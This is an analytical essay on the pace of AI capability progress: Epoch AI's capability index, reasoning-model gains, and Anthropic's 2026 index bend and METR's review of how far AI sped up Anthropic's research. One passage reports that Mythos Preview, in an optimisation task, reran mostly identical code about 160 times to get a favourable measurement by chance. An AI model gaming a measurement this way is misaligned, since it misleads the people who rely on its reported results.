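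Epoch AI's subject indices show where a model is strong relative to others. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering, against an overall ECI of 166. The indices do not show which subject has advanced fastest since 2024, because Epoch AI scales each one to the level of the general index.

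Recent tests outside mathematics have produced mixed results. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), reports that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the top two on the ECI, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. Neither test has results from before 2024, so neither can show whether progress changed pace that year.

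Developers can also train towards well-known benchmarks, which would make the ECI overstate some models' capability. Epoch AI sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than others. That difference alone would not create the speed-up, because closed models set nearly all the records. But a general increase in such training around 2024 could, and the index has no direct protection against it.

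### Related models with and without reasoning

Comparing a reasoning model with a closely related model that lacks the extra training avoids most of the problems with fitting trends. The two models come out at nearly the same time, so the result doesn't depend on the choice of break date or frontier series, or on the slow year after GPT-4. Epoch AI's data allow four such comparisons.

| Without reasoning | ECI | With reasoning | ECI | Gap |
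|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (December 2024) | 135.2 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (January 2025) | 136.2 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 133.1 | DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct (July 2025) | 139.0 | Qwen3-235B Thinking (July 2025) | 144.8 | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 140.6 | Kimi K2 Thinking (November 2025) | 146.1 | 5.5 |

The average gap is 4.7 points, the same as the jump between the two trend lines in September 2024. The match is partly luck, since the gaps vary widely and each score has an error of several points, but it supports the view that the jump was real and that reasoning caused it. DeepSeek's gain also required little extra training. Epoch AI estimates that R1 used about 18% more training compute than V3, and its score rose by about as much as the frontier had gained per year before the jump.

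These pairs are better evidence for the jump than for the change in slope. If reasoning added the same 5 or 6 points to every model, the frontier would have jumped once and then continued at its old pace. The line gets steeper only if that gap grows or the underlying models improve faster. The last three pairs show no growth in the gap during 2025, though it may have grown since. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scores 15 points above GPT-5.5 Instant, but those two models may differ in more than reasoning.

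Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that reasoning had about the same effect as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. On Ho and colleagues' scale, a tenfold increase adds about 0.4 units, or between eight and nine months of progress at their average pace. This is close to the jump of about nine months between the ECI trend lines, which was calculated by a quite different method, but the tenfold estimate is too uncertain to make the comparison a strict test.

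Gains from reasoning also differ between subjects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain, measured as equivalent compute, was four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. When Epoch AI compared pairs of models across its benchmarks, about 10% of the benchmarks showed almost no improvement, while scores on most of the others rose by more than five percentage points. Models gained little at locating photographs on GeoBench or at writing fiction. Ease of checking does not explain every case, since reasoning models also did well on AidanBench, a test of creative open-ended answers.

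Epoch AI lists several weaknesses in its estimate. Even with extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as much as 3.5 Sonnet. The calculation also leaves out other improvements to the training of ordinary models, which could understate the value of reasoning. And benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with clear answers, where reasoning helps most.

Tests with reasoning switched off show how much models have improved for reasons other than longer thinking. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports a September 2026 test in which models had to answer without writing any reasoning first.

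| Benchmark | GPT-5.5, no reasoning (%) | GPT-6 Astra, no reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 64 | 89 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 28 | 92 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1 | 55 |
| Causal reasoning | 44 | 100 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |

Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of 37 benchmarks, with an average gain of 19.5 points. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.5 scores 85% on ARC-AGI-2, according to Doroshenko's compilation of benchmark results. The question sets may differ, but that would not explain the gap between 85% and the 1% it scores without reasoning. Nearly all of GPT-5.5's ability on these puzzles came from reasoning at length, and within months a successor could solve more than half of them without it.

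This is evidence that progress has not come only from using more inference compute to produce longer answers. If it had, scores with reasoning off would have stayed the same. The comparison is imperfect because Astra received a different prompt and answered each question only once. It also doesn't show why Astra improved, since more pretraining, better methods and more reinforcement learning could each raise the score with reasoning off.

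*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* also gives a best guess that, without written reasoning, Astra can do tasks that take humans 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. The same group had earlier forecast 7 minutes by 2028. The new estimate is weak because Astra scored 98% or more on ten of the benchmarks and the suite has few long tasks. The direct fit gives 2.5 hours, which the researchers reduced to 19 minutes by adding ten hypothetical benchmarks of long tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. The scores on individual benchmarks are better evidence of the improvement.

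### The argument that the faster pace is temporary

Many people who accept the speed-up expect it to fade. They argue that reinforcement learning began from a very low base, so developers could increase it much faster than their total compute. Suppose a developer's total training compute grows fourfold a year, and it uses 1% of the total for reinforcement learning. If the amount used for reinforcement learning grows sixteenfold a year, its share rises to 4%, 16% and then 64%. After that, it can't grow much faster than the total, so its growth falls to about fourfold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If capability depended on the logarithm of reinforcement learning compute, progress would also slow by half, even though the method still worked as well as before.

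*METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that the doubling time had been about 3.5 months since 2024, down from seven months before. It forecast a return towards the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, when reinforcement learning would take up a sizable part of compute spending. In one of its scenarios, the doubling time is back to seven months by the end of 2026. Such a slowdown would not erase the earlier gains. After two years of faster doublings, time horizons are about ten times as long as the old trend would have made them, which puts them two years ahead of it.

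The forecast depends on how far reinforcement learning's share of compute has already risen. Epoch AI estimates that o3, released in April 2025, used about 10% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Three months later, a slide from the AI company xAI at the launch of Grok 4 implied that the two amounts were equal. At the growth rates in the example, a developer that started from o3's level would take about 15 months to make them equal, reaching that point in roughly the middle of 2026. A fast pace until then is therefore consistent with the argument.

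xAI offers an early test, because its share was apparently high by July 2025. In Epoch AI's data, the company gained 7.8 points in the three months between Grok 3 and Grok 4, and only 9.2 in the 13 months from Grok 4 to Grok 4.6. That is a pace of 8.5 points a year, well below the frontier's 14. This is what the low-base argument predicts, but it concerns one company, which may have fallen behind for other reasons.

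A comment on *METR Time Horizons* points to a possible slowdown in METR's data. The horizon at 80% success rose quickly up to o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope, with GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 lying on the same straight line. The 50% horizon showed no such change. METR estimates separately for each model how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, so noise in that estimate can make the two horizons diverge. The 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 was also very uncertain.

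Inference compute could also have started from a low base. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Anthropic's November 2026 model wrote 275 million tokens to complete the firm's set of tests, compared with a median of 73 million. It cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task. Developers can't keep multiplying token use, spending and running time for long. The gains from extra effort are also already shrinking. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 43 on the firm's index at low effort, 52 at medium and 57 at maximum.

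By late 2026, the frontier had not slowed. The ECI record rose at just under 15 points a year both from o1-mini to GPT-5 and from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. No model then beat Fable 5 for at least two months, and by mid-August the record was 2 points below the trend line. GPT-6 Astra ended the pause in September. METR's time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months in November.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November with an ECI of 174. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as above the trend for reasoning models and give the previous record as 169. The line Epoch AI fitted in September gives about 168 for that date, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so the new model was at the upper edge of the interval. If the frontier had returned to the old pace after Fable 5 in June, the record would have been about 165.

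The comparison is slightly uneven because Epoch AI had just adopted its Bayesian method, which moved the scores of stronger models by about one point on average. Some scores moved more between reports. Astra's, for example, went from 166 to 169. A shift of that size could explain part of the 6-point gap between 174 and the trend, but it cannot account for the 9-point gap between 174 and the old pace. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point". The forecast of a slowdown could still come true in 2027.

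## The 2026 bend in Anthropic's capability index

In April 2026, a year and a half after the first reasoning models, Anthropic reported another speed-up, this time only in its own models. The evidence is in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company offered only to selected partners because it was unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

Anthropic watches the pace of AI progress because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. A model crosses one of the policy's thresholds if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automating research roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. The company fears a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. More staff or more computers can also speed up progress, so a faster trend doesn't by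 itself mean a model has crossed the threshold, but Anthropic treats a steady trend as good evidence that AI has not sped up progress. However, the trend could also stay steady if AI assistance were offsetting a slowdown from other causes, such as ideas becoming harder to find.

### How Anthropic measured the bend

Anthropic copied Epoch AI's method, including the item response model that puts models and benchmarks on one scale, and called the result the Anthropic ECI, or AECI. The fit covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few models and benchmarks appear in both the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores. The trend line uses only Anthropic models that set a new record, each at the thinking and effort settings that gave its highest score.

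Anthropic then fitted a line with one bend and divided the slope after the bend by the slope before it. It did this with the bend at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. The table gives the lowest and highest ratios.

| Breakpoint | Earlier pace (points a year) | Later pace (points a year) | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

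The choice of breakpoint hardly changes the earlier pace but can more than double the later one. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the ratio of 4.3 depends on one new model and its release date. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the ratio would have been about half as large. The lower ratio is better supported because its later segment is longer and includes another model.

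Mythos Preview's score is uncertain because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it. When scores are near the ceiling, a few faulty questions can noticeably shift the estimate. Anthropic calculated error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This method underestimates the uncertainty because the subsets overlap, but even so, Anthropic described the error bars for Mythos Preview as "quite large".

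Anthropic also repeated the analysis without certain families of benchmarks and groups of models. It then rebuilt the index at each past release date from the data available at the time, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it comes out. This is a good test for false alarms, but Anthropic published no ratios from it. The company described the slope ratio as relatively stable in one place but wrote in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly with the data and method. The direction of the bend therefore seems more certain than its size.

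### Four arguments that AI was not the cause

Anthropic concluded that AI assistance had not doubled the pace of progress, and gave four arguments.

The most direct one comes from interviews. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, who reported that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. The company withheld the details as too sensitive but told external reviewers more. Interviews are good for tracing a few large ideas but poor for adding up many small savings. Researchers may rightly credit an idea to a colleague even if AI agents wrote the code that tested it and ruled out ten alternatives. Later evidence partly supports Anthropic, however. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR, which reviewed the company's internal data in the autumn, judged that factors other than AI probably played a large role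 in the acceleration of late 2025.

The argument from timing is sound, but it rules out only Mythos Preview as the cause of the bend. Progress up to Mythos Preview came from work done with earlier models, and Anthropic's staff had used an early version of it widely for only six weeks when the company published the system card. Earlier models could still have caused the bend.

Anthropic's third argument is that a gain in individual productivity produces a smaller gain in overall progress. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Because testing new ideas also takes compute, Anthropic calculated that overall progress would less than double. The company estimated that doubling it would require about a fortyfold increase in productivity.

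That last figure depends on how strongly progress responds to research labour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has proposed an equation that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also uses:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If labour rises fourfold while research compute stays the same, software progress becomes 2.1 times as fast. Greenblatt estimates that overall progress would then be about 1.75 times as fast, which fits the equation if software accounts for two-thirds of progress. With the same share, Anthropic's estimate implies an exponent for labour of only about 0.25. The table compares the two estimates.

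| Rise in productivity | Overall pace, exponent 0.55 | Overall pace, exponent 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.3× | 1.1× |
| 4× | 1.8× | 1.3× |
| 12× | 2.9× | 1.6× |
| 40× | 5.4× | 2.0× |

With either exponent, a fourfold rise is too small to double progress, so Anthropic's conclusion holds. But with Greenblatt's exponent, a rise of just over fivefold would be enough, so the company would have been close to its threshold rather than a factor of ten away.

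The fourfold figure is doubtful too. It comes from an informal Slack poll that 130 people chose to answer. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls it very unlikely that AI assistance was worth as much as letting every employee fit four hours of work into each hour. METR (2026) found a similar gap in a survey of AI users. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but estimates of the gain in value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Kwa (2026), also of METR, argues for a larger effect. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output if that code was as good and as concise as before. Other METR staff disagree with the calculation.

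Anthropic investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. Each contribution was real, but smaller than staff first thought or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that it concentrated on positive claims. Checking those helps to correct exaggeration but can't reveal contributions that nobody noticed.

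Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be below the threshold mainly because, in its experience of working with the model, it did not seem close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In one optimisation task, the model ran about 160 further experiments, mostly on identical code, to get a favourable measurement by chance. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it. Such surveys are weak evidence. In a May review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic wrote that it was less confident in its conclusion about Mythos Preview than in its conclusion about any previous model.

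### Other explanations for one high score

According to leaked information, Mythos Preview belongs to a new tier of models larger than Anthropic's Opus models. If Anthropic used an unusually large amount of compute to build it, the score could have jumped without any change in the returns to compute or the pace of research. In that case, progress would slow again once compute growth returned to normal.

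The choice of benchmarks could also have exaggerated the bend. Anthropic considers this its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could emphasise or downplay the new model's strengths. It used the capability tests its teams already tracked, which avoids choosing tests to suit the result. But a company tends to track the abilities it is trying to improve, so the index may give those abilities more weight than an outsider's index would.

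Ramez Naam had Claude convert the AECI scores to Epoch AI's public scale, which made Mythos Preview's result look less impressive. At least one converted score, for Claude 3 Opus, doesn't match the published value, so the calculation may contain errors. A linear conversion would leave the ratio of Anthropic's slopes unchanged, so the bend can shrink only if the conversion is nonlinear or the comparison includes other developers' models. In the second case, Anthropic may have improved unusually fast because it was catching up with other developers.

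### Opus 4.7 and the models that followed

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. In the Opus 4.7 system card, the company drew a line through its eight record-holding models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, or about five months of progress at that rate, and Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, or less than one month.

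If better research methods had improved all of Anthropic's models, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. Its ordinary score suggests that something particular to Mythos Preview, such as its size, produced much of the gain. This evidence is limited because Anthropic may have started training Opus 4.7 before its newest methods were ready.

Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope ratio, because it scored below Mythos Preview and the trend includes only record-holders. This rule makes the method slow to correct a false alarm. One unusually good model can raise the ratio at once, but models on the old trend can't bring it down until they beat the record, which would take about five months in this case.

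Later models made a single jump less plausible. METR's chart of AECI scores includes several models that Anthropic never released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of the public models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in the rate of improvement, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out. Including them raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7, reported in a system card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, to about 1.9.

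A jump could still account for part of the rise. In the forum post *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used Claude to redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace also fit the data well. The ratio was 1.69 if the faster pace was assumed to start ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to use it. These are informal fits to a handful of models, and dprkay warns that the apparent pattern could be noise.

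The same charts weaken the argument from Opus 4.7. By the autumn, Claude Opus 5.5 was close to the trend line for the larger Mythos models. Opus scores had been rising by about 35 points a year, while Mythos scores had been rising by 27 to 29. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones indefinitely, and dprkay suggests they were catching up partly through distillation from Mythos models.

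### METR's outside review

On 5 November, METR published the most detailed outside check of the claim. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on benchmark scores, records of training compute, staff numbers, data on AI use and about fifteen interviews. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic but had free use of its models, mainly for data analysis. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

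Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. The removed material includes key intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so access to it would not necessarily settle the question.

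METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. The earlier period starts late enough to avoid the slow year after GPT-4, which strongly affects Epoch AI's estimate of the 2024 speed-up. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Analysis of AECI scores | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
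| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The 95% interval covers only errors in the models' scores, as Brinsa explains. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 comes from changing the assumed distribution of task difficulty, which changes the vertical scale, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. To reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1.1, a scale would have to make a point of recent progress worth about 40% less relative to a point of earlier progress, and the scores can't rule out such a scale.

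METR gives two possible reasons why the ratio is lower when all developers are included. The AECI may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. If the first is right, part of the acceleration is an artifact. An earlier pace only 36% higher would lower the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4, assuming the later pace is unchanged. Brinsa also points to a relatively slow period at Anthropic before late 2025, which could make ordinary progress afterwards look like an acceleration.

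Most of the METR team concluded from the chart and the redacted evidence that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though a factor near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. It is much less clear how far the improvement extends to open-ended work. Many of Anthropic's own benchmarks have also become too easy to measure further progress well.

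### Dividing the credit between people, compute and AI

AECI scores show how fast models improved, but explaining why requires compute records and interviews. Based on the compute records, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, which counts against the simplest explanation based on larger models. Compute could still have jumped between individual models, since, as dprkay notes, Mythos Preview may have been on the usual compute trend while Opus 4.7 was below it.

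METR is less certain about AI's role. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up to attribute to AI. One researcher said that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but tried far more with AI help. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

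If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level. In informal polls that October, staff said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times as fast at their own work. Applying the two exponents in the earlier table to that figure gives an overall speedup of 1.6 or 2.9 times. METR's estimate falls between the two, closer to the result from Anthropic's assumptions, but METR regards the polls as very loose evidence.

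Compute can also speed up progress through experiments, and METR's finding on training compute doesn't rule this out. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. In Greenblatt's equation, a fourfold rise in research compute makes software progress 1.9 times as fast even if labour doesn't change. But much of the spending may have gone on things other than research, such as serving customers. Compute also grew during the earlier period, when progress was slower, so its growth can't explain the whole change unless research compute began to grow faster or yield more progress.

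Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute probably did speed up, because AI lets researchers test more ideas, which makes extra compute for experiments more valuable and gives companies a reason to buy more. Tadepalli estimates that if research compute grew in proportion to the gain from AI, AI's share of the acceleration would fall below 50%. As a rough calculation, multiplying METR's 80% by the labour exponent of 0.55 gives 44%.

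There may be no single correct way to divide the credit. Suppose AI doubles effective labour and the company doubles research compute in response, so that software progress doubles. Without the extra labour, progress would be 1.37 times as fast as before, and 63% of the increase would disappear. Without the extra compute, it would be 1.46 times as fast, and 54% would disappear. The two shares add up to 117% because each input makes the other more productive. An analyst who asks what would happen without AI may also count the extra compute as an effect of AI, since the company bought it to make use of the faster researchers.

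The answer affects whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold. According to Brinsa, the company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

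Mowshowitz quotes a comment in which Cotra concluded, after METR's November assessment, that AI had already caused the "dramatic acceleration" described in Anthropic's policy. Under METR's central estimates, AI alone sped up progress by a factor of 1.8, slightly less than a doubling. If total progress were 1.3 or 3 times as fast as before, and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, that factor would be 1.2 or 2.6. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. AI could therefore soon double the pace of progress, even if it had not done so by October.
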